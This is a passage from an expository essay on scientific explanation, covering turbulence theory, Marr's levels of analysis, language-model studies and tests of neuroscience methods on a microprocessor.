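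Marc Lange objected in 2015 that if air and the lattice gas simply belong to the same class, air should explain the lattice gas as well as the lattice gas explains air. He added that belonging to the class is a shared feature, so Batterman and Rice were still relying on the view they rejected. McKenna (2021) replies in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many fluids, and that neither the model nor any single fluid is supposed to explain the other. This answers Lange's first objection better than his second, because air and the lattice gas do seem to share conservation and symmetry. Povich (2018) argues in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* that renormalization, at least by itself, can't explain everything Batterman and Rice use it to explain.

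Physicists can accept much of this criticism and still learn from the example. Kadanoff and two colleagues reported in 1989 that a lattice gas flowing through a channel has a parabolic speed profile, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls, as a real fluid does in smooth flow. That match could be luck unless there is an argument that the other details don't affect the profile. The same doubt applies to an artificial network that gives the same outputs as a brain.

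### Why most details stop mattering

In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues used *Fisher information* to measure how details lose their importance. Fisher information measures how noticeably a small change in a model's parameters would change the data. In their simplest model, particles hop along a line of sites. Seven parameters give the chances that a particle stays where it is or moves one, two or three sites left or right.

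After one step, the share of particles at each site directly gives one of the parameters, and all seven are equally easy to measure. After several steps, the data mainly determine three combinations of the parameters: how fast the total number of particles grows or shrinks, how fast the particles drift to one side, and how fast they spread out. Finer features, such as whether the spread is lopsided, become harder to detect with every step.

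For example, two different hopping rules fit this model. Under rule A, a particle always moves one site, left or right with equal chances. Under rule B, it stays put three quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two sites, left or right with equal chances. Under both rules, the average movement per step is zero and the average squared movement is 1. After one step, no particle following rule A is at its starting point, while 75 per cent of those following rule B are. After 100 steps, the figures are 7.96 and 7.99 per cent, and both groups have spread into nearly the same bell curve. By then, it would take millions of particles to tell the rules apart by counting only those at the starting point.

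This is why people can't work out the shape of a water molecule by watching ink spread through water, and don't need to know that shape to predict the spreading once they know its rate. Machta and colleagues trace the effect to the ratio between the scale of the hops and the scale of the observations. They found a similar ranking of parameters in models from other fields, including a model of signals in cells and a neural network, but they note that many such models have no clear gap between scales and can't be simplified in the same systematic way. The ranking appears when people measure the collective result, but they should not expect it in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time.

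### From fields to a lift coefficient

Even with only a few fields and constants, testing every combination of conditions would take many experiments. For wings of one shape, at speeds well below the speed of sound, five quantities could affect the lift: the angle α at which the wing meets the air, its chord c, its speed U, and the density ρ and viscosity μ of the air. Testing ten values of each in every combination would require 100,000 tests.

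Dimensional analysis, which compares the units of the quantities, removes most of this work. The unit of force is kg·m/s², and ρU²c² has the same unit:

(kg/m³) × (m/s)² × m² = kg·m/s²

Lift divided by ρU²c² is therefore a pure number, with the same value in metres as in feet. A pure number of this kind can depend only on other pure numbers. The angle is one. Apart from its own powers and functions, the only other one that density, speed, chord and viscosity can form is ρUc/μ, the Reynolds number. If S is the area of the wing, it follows that

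lift = ½ρU²S × C(α, Re)

The lift coefficient C depends on only two numbers, so ten values of each now require 100 tests.

The same reasoning explains why a model in a wind tunnel can stand in for an aircraft. The example wing, with a 1 m chord in a 15 m/s wind, has a Reynolds number of one million. A quarter-size model has the same Reynolds number at 60 m/s, so at the same angle it must have the same lift coefficient. Here the lift in newtons is also the same, because the model has a sixteenth of the area and the square of the speed is 16 times greater.

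Airliners are harder to model. A 1/20-scale model would need 20 times the airliner's speed, which is much faster than sound, so the air would compress in ways it doesn't around the real aircraft. In the 1920s American engineers at Langley, Virginia, built a wind tunnel inside a steel tank and filled it with air at 20 times normal pressure. This made the air 20 times denser but hardly changed its viscosity, so a small model could reach a realistic Reynolds number at an ordinary speed.

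Dimensional analysis does not supply the coefficient itself, which has to come from tests or from a theory such as the circulation theory of lift. The method also gives wrong answers if the list of quantities is incomplete. An engineer who left out viscosity would conclude that a wing's drag coefficient depends only on its angle, and would miss the effects of the boundary layer.

### Averages that do not close

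At high Reynolds numbers, the fields become complicated. If the boundary layer on the example wing is turbulent from the front edge, the friction rises from 0.36 to about 1.3 newtons per metre of span, because swirling air carries momentum towards the surface much faster than molecules do. The lift changes little. The figure of 1.3 comes from Prandtl's formula for turbulent friction, which agrees well with experiments. But he based the formula on measurements in pipes, and nobody has derived it from the Navier–Stokes equations alone.

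Reynolds suggested in 1895 averaging the equations instead of following every swirl. This is difficult because the equations multiply velocities together. Suppose the speed at some point is 8 m/s half the time and 12 m/s the other half. The average is 10, and its square is 100. But the average of the squares is (64 + 144)/2 = 104. The extra 4 is the average square of the fluctuations, which can't be calculated from the average speed alone.

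Let ⟨ ⟩ stand for an average and u′ for the difference between the velocity and its average. For a fluid of constant density, the averaged equation is

ρ(∂⟨uᵢ⟩/∂t + ⟨uⱼ⟩ ∂⟨uᵢ⟩/∂xⱼ) = −∂⟨p⟩/∂xᵢ + μ∇²⟨uᵢ⟩ − ρ ∂⟨u′ᵢu′ⱼ⟩/∂xⱼ

where i and j each stand for one of the three directions in space, and one adds up the terms over j. The left side is the density times the acceleration of the average flow. The terms on the right come from pressure, ordinary friction and the momentum that the fluctuations carry.

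Before averaging, there were four equations (three for momentum and one for mass) and four unknowns (three velocity components and the pressure). The last term adds six unknowns, the averages ⟨u′ᵢu′ⱼ⟩, and no equations. One can derive equations for these six, but they contain averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, whose own equations contain averages of four, and so on without end. Physicists call this the *closure problem*.

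Engineers deal with turbulence by adding an assumption. The oldest, which Joseph Boussinesq proposed in 1877, is that eddies act like extra viscosity. Many programs that aircraft designers use today rely on versions of this idea, with constants fitted to simple flows. Their predictions are often good while the air follows the surface, but less reliable once it separates.

The extra viscosity can only be approximate, because turbulence does not have the gap between scales that makes ordinary viscosity work. A molecule moves 70 nanometres between collisions, while the velocity of the air changes over millimetres or more. But the largest eddies are about as wide as the layer or wake they move in, so the momentum they carry depends on conditions across the whole layer and on what happened upstream, not only on the average flow at one point.

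Some systems have a short description even without a gap between scales. At the temperature where a magnet loses its magnetism, it contains patches of aligned atoms of all sizes. Machta and colleagues also simulated a simple model of such a magnet, a 64 by 64 grid of arrows that each point up or down, with 13 parameters. As they recorded fewer and fewer of the arrows, the difference from the critical temperature and the strength of the outside magnetic field stayed important, while the rest became less so. How magnetism vanishes near that temperature also hardly depends on the material. Boghosian gives an exponent of about 0.33 for three-dimensional systems with the same up-down symmetry.

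### Kolmogorov's theory

Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a similarly general account of turbulence in 1941. He pictured large eddies breaking up and passing their energy to smaller ones, until the eddies are so small that viscosity turns the energy into heat. For sizes much smaller than the largest eddies and much larger than the smallest, he assumed that the statistics of the flow depend only on the size, r, and on ε, the energy that each kilogram of fluid passes on per second.

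ε has units of m²/s³, so the only speed one can make from ε and a distance r is (εr)^(1/3). This must therefore set the typical difference in velocity between two points a distance r apart. Doubling the distance multiplies the difference by 1.26. In general, the average of the pth power of the difference should grow as r^(p/3), whether the turbulence is in a river, a jet engine or the atmosphere.

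For the square of the velocity difference, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.67, and experiments give about 0.70. Measurements in a tidal channel in British Columbia, published in 1962, agreed with an equivalent prediction over a wide range of eddy sizes. Kolmogorov also derived an exact law for the cube of the difference from the Navier–Stokes equations, under a few assumptions about the flow. The theory is clearly wrong for higher powers. For the sixth power, it predicts an exponent of 2, but the measured value is about 1.8, which amounts to an error of about a factor of four across a thousandfold range of sizes. An average of sixth powers depends mainly on rare, violent differences in velocity.

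The reason is that turbulence turns most of its energy into heat in small, intense regions with calmer fluid between them, a pattern called *intermittency*, so one average value of ε is not enough to describe the flow. In 1994 Zhen-Su She and Emmanuel Leveque published a formula that closely fits the measured exponents, but it depends on a guess about the shape of the most intense regions. Nobody has derived the exponents from the Navier–Stokes equations.

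OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) addresses a different question, whether the speed of a smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time. It presents an AI-generated proof that this can happen if an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, said that it had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. But mathematicians have not finished checking the proof, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge-led team found a mismatch between the written version and the computer-checked one. Even a correct proof would show only that some specially constructed flow breaks down, and would not give the exponents or average drag of ordinary turbulence.

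### What complete data have explained

A computer can avoid the closure problem by solving the equations for every eddy, a method known as *direct numerical simulation*. Kolmogorov's theory gives a rough estimate of the cost. The smallest eddies have a size of about (ν³/ε)^(1/4), where ν is the kinematic viscosity. Large eddies of size L and speed U lose most of their energy in about the time they take to turn once, L/U, so ε is roughly U³/L. Putting this into the formula gives a smallest size of about L/Re^(3/4), where Re is the Reynolds number of the large eddies. The grid needs about Re^(3/4) points in each of three directions, or

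Re^(3/4) × Re^(3/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re^(9/4)

points in all. Multiplying the Reynolds number by 10 therefore multiplies the number of points by nearly 180. At a Reynolds number of one million, the grid needs about 30 trillion points, and at 50 million, typical of an airliner's wing, about 200,000 trillion. The estimate is crude for a wing, where turbulence fills only thin layers and the wake. P. K. Yeung and colleagues have simulated turbulence in a box with 35 trillion points, using one of the world's largest supercomputers.

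Smaller simulations have been useful for much longer. In 1987 John Kim, Parviz Moin and Robert Moser simulated turbulent flow between two flat walls with about four million points. The simulated averages largely agreed with experiments, and the researchers could also read off quantities that no probe could measure everywhere at once, such as pressure.

Researchers learned more when they began to alter the simulations. Experimenters had already seen long streaks of slow and fast fluid near walls. In 1991 Javier Jiménez and Moin kept narrowing the simulated channel until the turbulence died out, and found that the turbulence needed room for about one pair of streaks. In 1999 Jiménez and Alfredo Pinelli changed the equations to suppress the streaks near a wall, which nobody could do with real water, and the turbulence there died out too. These and other experiments support a fairly simple account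 of how turbulence near a wall keeps going. Long vortices lift slow fluid away from the wall and form streaks, the streaks become unstable, and their break-up creates new vortices.

So complete data did help to explain turbulence, especially when researchers could intervene as well as observe. But the cycle of streaks and vortices gives neither a closure for the averaged equations nor Kolmogorov's missing exponents, even though researchers have had access to every velocity in such flows for nearly four decades. Limited computing power may be part of the remaining problem, since most of the simulations have much lower Reynolds numbers than the flow over an airliner's wing. But researchers don't lack measurements of the flows they can already simulate in full. For those, they may need a better idea, or there may be no short closure to find.

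## The argument that computation must be explained at its own level

Researchers with complete data on turbulent flow still needed a better idea, and they could not tell from the data what kind to look for. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who joined MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory in the 1970s, thought the idea missing from the study of brains was a statement of what the brain computes. He argued that studying neurons alone would never supply one.

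The physiologist Horace Barlow had put forward the opposite view in 1972, as a deliberately blunt "dogma". He held that an account of what single nerve cells do and how they respond to each other is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". If he was right, the obstacle to understanding the brain is measurement, and people will overcome it by recording enough cells.

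### Three levels and a cash register

Marr developed his alternative with Tomaso Poggio. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four levels of description. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, reduced them to three. The *computational* level covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The *algorithmic* level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

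Marr's example is a supermarket till, which computes addition. To explain why it adds, he lists what shoppers expect. Buying nothing adds nothing to the bill, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for them in two piles doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. The usual algorithm writes prices in decimal digits, adds from the right and carries. Wheels, transistors or a child with a pencil can carry out these steps.

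The four expectations don't quite define addition, though Marr says they do. A till that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root of the sum would meet all four, but it would charge about 4.50 for items priced at 3 and 4. If we also expect n items at a penny each to cost n pence, then addition is the only operation that fits for prices in whole pence.

### How an owl finds a mouse

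A barn owl can catch a mouse in total darkness by listening. Sound from the right reaches its right ear first, and geometry determines by how much. If the ears are a distance d apart, sound from an angle θ to one side travels an extra d sin θ to the farther ear, so it arrives there later by

Δt = (d sin θ)/c

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 m/s. With ears 6 cm apart, the delay is 175 microseconds for a sound directly to one side and 9 microseconds for a sound 3 degrees from straight ahead. Owls can locate sounds about that accurately, although a single spike lasts more than 100 times as long as the smaller delay.

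This equation is the core of the computational level. It gives the quantity the owl has to work out and shows why a time difference is enough to find it. It also predicts mistakes without any knowledge of the owl's brain. A steady tone of 5,000 cycles per second repeats every 200 microseconds, so a lead of 50 microseconds at the right ear can't be distinguished from a lead of 150 microseconds at the left. An owl could therefore confuse a tone 17 degrees to the right with one 59 degrees to the left. Owls do make such mistakes when a sound contains only a narrow range of frequencies.

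In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for finding the direction of a sound. Signals from the two ears enter a row of detectors from opposite ends, and each detector responds most strongly when both signals reach it at the same time. If a sound reaches the right ear 50 microseconds before the left, the signals meet at the detector that the right ear's signal takes 50 microseconds longer to reach. The position of the most active detector therefore indicates where the sound came from.

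In 1988 Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi reported evidence of how the owl's brainstem implements the computation. Axons, the fibres that carry spikes, act as the delay lines. If spikes travel at 5 m/s, a millimetre of axon delays them by 200 microseconds.

The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow criticizes Marr's levels in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024), but he counts this case as a success for them, because Jeffress found the method by thinking about the problem, long before anyone had evidence of the circuit. Jeffress could not have shown by reasoning alone, however, that owls use it. Recordings from gerbils and guinea pigs suggest that some mammals instead compare the overall activity of two large groups of cells, one on each side of the brain. The equation is the same for both methods, so only measurement could show which one an animal uses.

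### The argument in steps

Marr's case runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain how a system computes, one has to say what it computes and why.
2. What a system computes depends on the task it performs.
3. Systems made of different parts can perform the same task, and a record of the parts and their activity does not mention the task.
4. So data about the parts, however complete, do not state what the system computes.
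5. So explaining a brain requires a theory of its tasks, which better instruments will not supply.

Barlow could accept that an explanation must say what a system computes, and reply that a good description of the cells reveals this. In 1953 he had found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving spots. In *In Defense of the Approach*, an imaginary conversation near the end of *Vision*, Marr cautiously describes the frog as detecting small, moving, black spots of about the right size. One has to know what frogs eat to add that the spots are usually flies and call the cells fly detectors.

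The main premise is that the task determines the computation. One example that supports it is an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The gate computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but it computes "or" if low voltage does, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. A perfect record of the voltages fits both descriptions. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) similarly argues that a computational description of a brain can follow the mechanism's causes faithfully and still be only an especially apt description rather than a property of the mechanism itself.

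The premise supports Marr's argument less if the data include the gate's surroundings. Someone who followed the wires to a vault that opens only when two people turn their keys would have good reason to choose "and". Similarly, a researcher who filmed an owl hunting while recording its neurons could learn a lot about the task. The argument shows that people have to look beyond the neurons, but they can observe and measure those surroundings too.

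Marr says that understanding perception from neurons alone "just cannot be done". His claim about the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies, is weaker. He says it is "too difficult" to understand from the transistors of an IBM computer. The difficulty depends on the system and the methods available, which is why Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later tried neuroscientists' methods on a microprocessor.

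Even if every step holds, the conclusion is only that a theory of the task is necessary, which leaves open whether present instruments are good enough. In their own work on stereo vision, the perception of depth from two eyes, Marr and Poggio published one algorithm in 1976 and another in 1979. Their theory of the task stayed the same, but experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the first algorithm. Without those experiments, they would have had the wrong account of the brain despite a sound theory of the task.

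### Support from philosophy and physics

Philosophers use the term *multiple realisability* when different parts can perform the same task. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam used the idea to argue that pain is not a particular state of the brain, since an octopus might feel pain with a very different nervous system. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences. Economic laws about money apply to coins, banknotes and cheques, which have no interesting physical property in common, so a physicist's description of every payment would leave out what makes them all payments.

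OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of choosing the option with the highest average payoff. A person could calculate every average, imagine a few outcomes and average those, or pick the option that pays best if the most likely outcome happens. These methods can lead to different choices. Someone using the last one would turn down a guaranteed gain of 1 for a bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning 10 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 20, although the bet loses 2 on average. Whether two systems perform the same task therefore depends on how much detail we use to describe it.

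Multiple realisability resembles the universality of air and the lattice gas, but physicists can calculate which details of the particles stop mattering in those fluids. Nobody has a comparable calculation for neurons, so the examples of the octopus and the banknotes don't show which details of a brain we can safely ignore.

The physicist Philip Anderson made a broader case for separate levels in his 1972 article "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that people could work out everything else from them. An ammonia molecule flips between two mirror-image shapes more than 20 billion times a second. A sugar molecule obeys the same quantum laws but stays left-handed or right-handed, and someone who knew only those laws would have trouble seeing that handedness was a useful concept. This supports the need for new ideas at each scale, but not Marr's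 premise, because a sugar molecule has no task.

In 1962 the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon explained that a separate higher level of description is likely to work for a system that is *nearly decomposable*, meaning that its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. One of his examples is heat in a building. Suppose temperature differences between desks in the same room halve every 10 minutes, while differences between rooms halve every 10 hours. After an hour, the differences between desks have shrunk to a sixty-fourth of their original size, but those between rooms are still at 93 per cent. One temperature per room is then enough to predict the next few hours. Finding out whether a brain divides up like this requires measuring its connections.

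### How much the levels constrain each other

Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected. This is true of ordinary computers, where programmers can choose a method for sorting a list without thinking about transistors. It is much less obvious for brains. Pillow quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said that for anyone who believes "the connection is the computation", Marr is simply wrong. The weights of an artificial network are similar, since they are both its program and its machinery.

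Around 1990 the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski argued that a brain has many scales of organisation, from molecules to whole systems, instead of a single layer of hardware, and that findings at one level rule out theories at another. For example, if a person recognises an object in half a second and each neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to respond, the brain has time for about 100 steps in a row. People can't be using a method that needs a thousand consecutive steps, however well it suits the task.

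When an imaginary questioner in *Vision* asks whether the levels are really independent, Marr answers "Not really", a concession his critics usually leave out. He grants that neurons may have no easy way to run the best method of judging shape from shading, and that people may rely on a "poor man's version". This damages the main premise, because the hardware would then help determine what the brain computes, and a theorist who studied only the problem would describe a computation the brain does not perform.

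Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, wanted to reconnect the levels. He recalled that they came from his research with Werner Reichardt on fly vision, where the top level was behaviour and the advice was to study every level at once. Marr replaced behaviour with computation, and the advice almost disappeared. Poggio also added learning as a level above computation, and evolution above learning. He reasoned that someone who knows how a machine learns to recognise objects can build one without understanding the algorithms it ends up with.

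Poggio printed two colleagues' objections. Keith Nishihara thought that learning has its own computational, algorithmic and mechanical levels. Joel Leibo suspected that evolution was just another learning algorithm, and couldn't see how anyone would describe a system completely at the level of learning. They seem to be right that a recipe for producing a system differs from a description of how it works, although some researchers now hope that the recipe will be easier to explain. In the same essay Poggio called deep networks probably "just a distraction", but later that year one of them won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

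Pillow's strongest evidence against Marr is the later success of networks trained on large sets of images. Marr advised researchers to begin with the task, but nobody has found a precise statement of what makes an image show a cat. His own proposals for vision were dead ends for computer vision, and the trained networks overtook them. Pillow adds that recordings led to discoveries that no theory of the task had predicted, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Máté Lengyel took the other side in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, and the University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind* describes his position as a pluralistic extension of Marr's original idea.

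The trained networks are strong evidence against Marr's advice on how to build a seeing machine. They are weaker evidence against his view of explanation, since people can't explain how a network that recognises cats works either. Similarly, the discovery of grid cells immediately raised the question of what the animal uses them for.

### Looking for the aerodynamics of a brain

Marr compared neurons with feathers and argued that we must understand aerodynamics before feathers and the shapes of wings make sense. In his account of the history of flight, people speculated about feathers, then copied the flapping of birds, and made a real advance only when they understood that a wing produces lift in accordance with Bernoulli's principle.

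In fact, the Wright brothers flew without that understanding. A more serious difficulty is that aerodynamics does not fit Marr's computational level very well. The goal of flight is to stay up, which is obvious without a theory. Aerodynamics is useful because it connects that goal to the shape and speed of a wing. Similarly, the equation for Δt connects the direction of a mouse to something an owl's ears can detect. The corresponding theory for a language model would have to connect its task to its behaviour and its internal workings.

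One candidate for the right level of explanation is the task. Ku, Campbell and colleagues start there in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) because engineers choose the training objective and therefore know it exactly. A language model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts from this that a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where how common it is should make no difference.

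The argument relies on Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of an answer, given a question, proportional to how common the answer is multiplied by how well it fits the question. Suppose a model is counting letters and 29 fits three times as well as 30, but 30 is five times as common in text. The odds then favour 30 by five to three. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, counted letters correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29. A follow-up in 2024 found a similar but weaker tendency in o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

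That is a success for an approach that doesn't involve looking inside the model. But nobody could have predicted the result from the task alone, because they would also need to know that 30 is more common than 29. *Embers of Autoregression* therefore defines the model's problem by its training task, training text and architecture. Once the architecture is part of the problem, the computational level is no longer independent of the levels below it.

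The training text is therefore a second candidate, but a full description of it would be enormous, although linguists have short descriptions of some of its patterns. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that anyone explaining language in a brain or a model will have to use or reinvent the concepts of linguistics. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly suggests that symbolic rules could be the right computational-level account, even if the mechanisms that approximate them are more like neural networks. Futrell and Mahowald also quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. His argument is fairly persuasive for pedestrians but less so for grammar, because linguists already have many of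 the rules.

The last candidate is a principle of optimality, which treats a system as doing the best possible job with the information it has. Ku and colleagues describe a test of this using the rules of probability. The chances that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 1, but GPT-4's estimates departed systematically from this and related rules, in ways that resembled people's errors. Ku and colleagues regard such departures as clues to the algorithm. They can be, but a theory that can accommodate both optimal behavior and departures from it is hard to refute. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* makes this complaint about neuroscience, calling Marr's framework a "rhetorical escape hatch" for people who claim that the brain is optimal without saying how neurons would do the calculation.

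### Similar predictions from different models

Research on reading shows how much a computational-level theory can leave open. According to surprisal theory, the less predictable a word is, the longer it takes to read. A word's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is its probability in context, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers now usually take these probabilities from language models and often treat the models as interchangeable.

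Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three small models, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, on 3,085 sentences that people had completed. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia were closely correlated (0.92). The researchers also estimated what each model would have predicted at each of its *layers*, the successive stages of its calculation. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probabilities of people's answers changed sharply at the last layer, while in Pythia they rose gradually. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that the models reach similar results by different algorithms, and connect this with Putnam's and Fodor's arguments. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that surprisal theory could not escape criticism by claiming to be about the computational level only.

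The linguists Philip Resnik, Nair and Phillips raise a related objection to using language models to explain human language. They argue that a model that matches people's behaviour may work quite differently inside. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the differences matter, but think the models can still suggest hypotheses about the brain.

Accounts differ on which of Marr's levels the inside of a network belongs to. Ku and colleagues place units and weights at the implementation level. But in the scheme that OECS describes, the architecture and learning procedure belong to the algorithmic level, and the implementation is the software and computer chips. This disagreement supports Pillow's complaint that the levels do not sort research cleanly.

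The layer-by-layer evidence is weaker than the 0.92 correlation. The researchers got predictions from early layers by applying the model's last step, which turns activations into probabilities, directly to those layers. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same table of numbers for input and output words, while Pythia uses two. The sharp and gradual changes could therefore come partly from how each model encodes words rather than from a difference in algorithm.

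## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

The differences that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found between language models are hard to verify because nobody has an independent account of how those models work. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, the computer scientist Eric Jonas describes a circular problem in which researchers need better data to judge their methods of analysis, but need methods they trust to judge whether the data would help.

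Researchers can test the methods on a system that people already understand. They call the known account of that system the *ground truth*. If a method fails to recover the ground truth even though researchers can record every part of the system, the failure isn't due to a lack of recordings.

### A broken radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed a test of this kind, jokingly but with a serious point. Following his school mathematics teacher's advice to try an approach on a problem with a known solution, he imagined biologists repairing an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts, knowing only that it is supposed to play music.

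Biologists would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove parts one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without a certain wire, which leads to a long metal rod he names the Most Important Component. Another finds radios that play without the rod but need a piece of graphite. A third finds a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. An engineer would probably recognise two aerials and the switch between wavebands. The biologists' findings are all true, but they still don't know that a radio selects one frequency and amplifies it.

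The biologists could use a complete catalogue of parts and connections to replace a part that had visibly burned. They would have little chance of fixing a radio whose adjustable parts were out of tune, since those parts would look normal. Lazebnik thought engineers do better because they have a precise language. A circuit diagram gives the relevant quantity for each part and lets people recognise a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. When colleagues objected that cells were too complex for this approach, he replied that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one.

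### Neuroscience on a games console

Lazebnik's biologists were imaginary, but Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in nearly identical form, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the circuits and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. They used this wiring to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. The simulation records the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

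Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that turn on the right circuits, carries it out, and fetches the next. It keeps the numbers it is working on in small storage units called registers. Its adding circuit is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

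Jonas and Kording first analysed the wiring, using a program that sorts neurons into types by their connections. It found several types of transistor in the part of the chip that holds three registers. One type stored values, two mostly inverted signals, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared set of wires. Jonas and Kording call such results "superficially impressive", because the transistors are all physically alike and the types didn't explain how the processor works. That seems slightly harsh, since knowing which parts store values and which invert signals would be a start on working out the logic gates.

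They next tested lesions by jamming each transistor in the "on" position and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped every game for 1,560. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) None of the 186 was designed for Donkey Kong, since the chip went on sale in 1975, six years before the game existed, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the lesions that one of them was a Donkey Kong transistor.

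Simple arithmetic circuits could produce this result. Suppose a jammed transistor stops an adder from carrying a 1 into its highest binary digit, which is worth 128. The adder still gets 20 + 30 right, but it adds 100 + 60 and gets 32 instead of 160. A game that adds large numbers while starting up may then crash, while one that adds only small numbers will run.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in brains. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect doesn't reveal what the silenced region does.

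Jonas and Kording then treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. Neuroscientists often plot a visual neuron's firing rate against some property of what the animal sees, and call the result a tuning curve. Some transistors had strong tuning curves for the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they examined closely had no direct role in setting brightness, and suspected that both brightness and transistor activity changed with the stage of the game.

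Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, as pairs of neurons often are. Yet a model that treated 64 transistors as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch together. Average activity over patches of the chip, similar to what an electrode or a brain scanner picks up, had rhythms that differed between regions and a spread of frequencies resembling a brain's. Some neuroscientists think such rhythms help brain regions communicate, but on the chip they were by-products of the computation.

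Jonas and Kording also tested *Granger causality*, a measure of whether one signal's past helps predict another signal better than that signal's own past does alone. The method correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

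Finally, they used *dimension reduction* to summarise the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of six signals. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six matched the clock that synchronises the chip's operations, and one matched the signal for reading or writing memory, both important parts of the design. But Jonas and Kording had chosen six because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they could recognise the matches only because they already knew what the 25 signals did.

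### Objections to the microprocessor test

Unlike a brain, a processor carries out one instruction at a time and was designed by engineers, and each of its transistors has far fewer inputs than a neuron. It is also more fragile. Jamming a single transistor stopped at least one game in about 55 per cent of cases, while most brains can lose a neuron without obvious harm. Jonas and Kording accept the need for caution in generalising from the chip to brains, but add that the chip should be easier to analyse because it has one type of transistor, no random noise and no hidden parts.

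This reply works better for some methods than for others. A tuning curve is more informative if neighbouring cells do similar jobs, which may be truer of brains than of chips. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster makes a similar point about lesions, using an experiment on young zebrafish. The experimenters recorded nearly every neuron while a fish swam against what looked like a current, then destroyed small groups of cells with a laser. The fish usually kept swimming, but somewhat differently, and damage to one area thought to be important for swimming made them swim more often. Researchers can learn more from a graded change like this than from whether a game starts. Benster still agrees that lesions across the whole chip would reveal little about how a processor works.

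The three games were also poor experiments. Each simulation lasted ten seconds, and nobody played the games. Starting any of them uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording concede that lesions would have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single operation, but say that neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that needs only one kind of computation. That defends the comparison with neuroscience but weakens their claim about unlimited data. They had unlimited recordings but ran few of the experiments that complete control of the chip made possible, so some of the failure may come from the choice of experiments rather than the methods of analysis.

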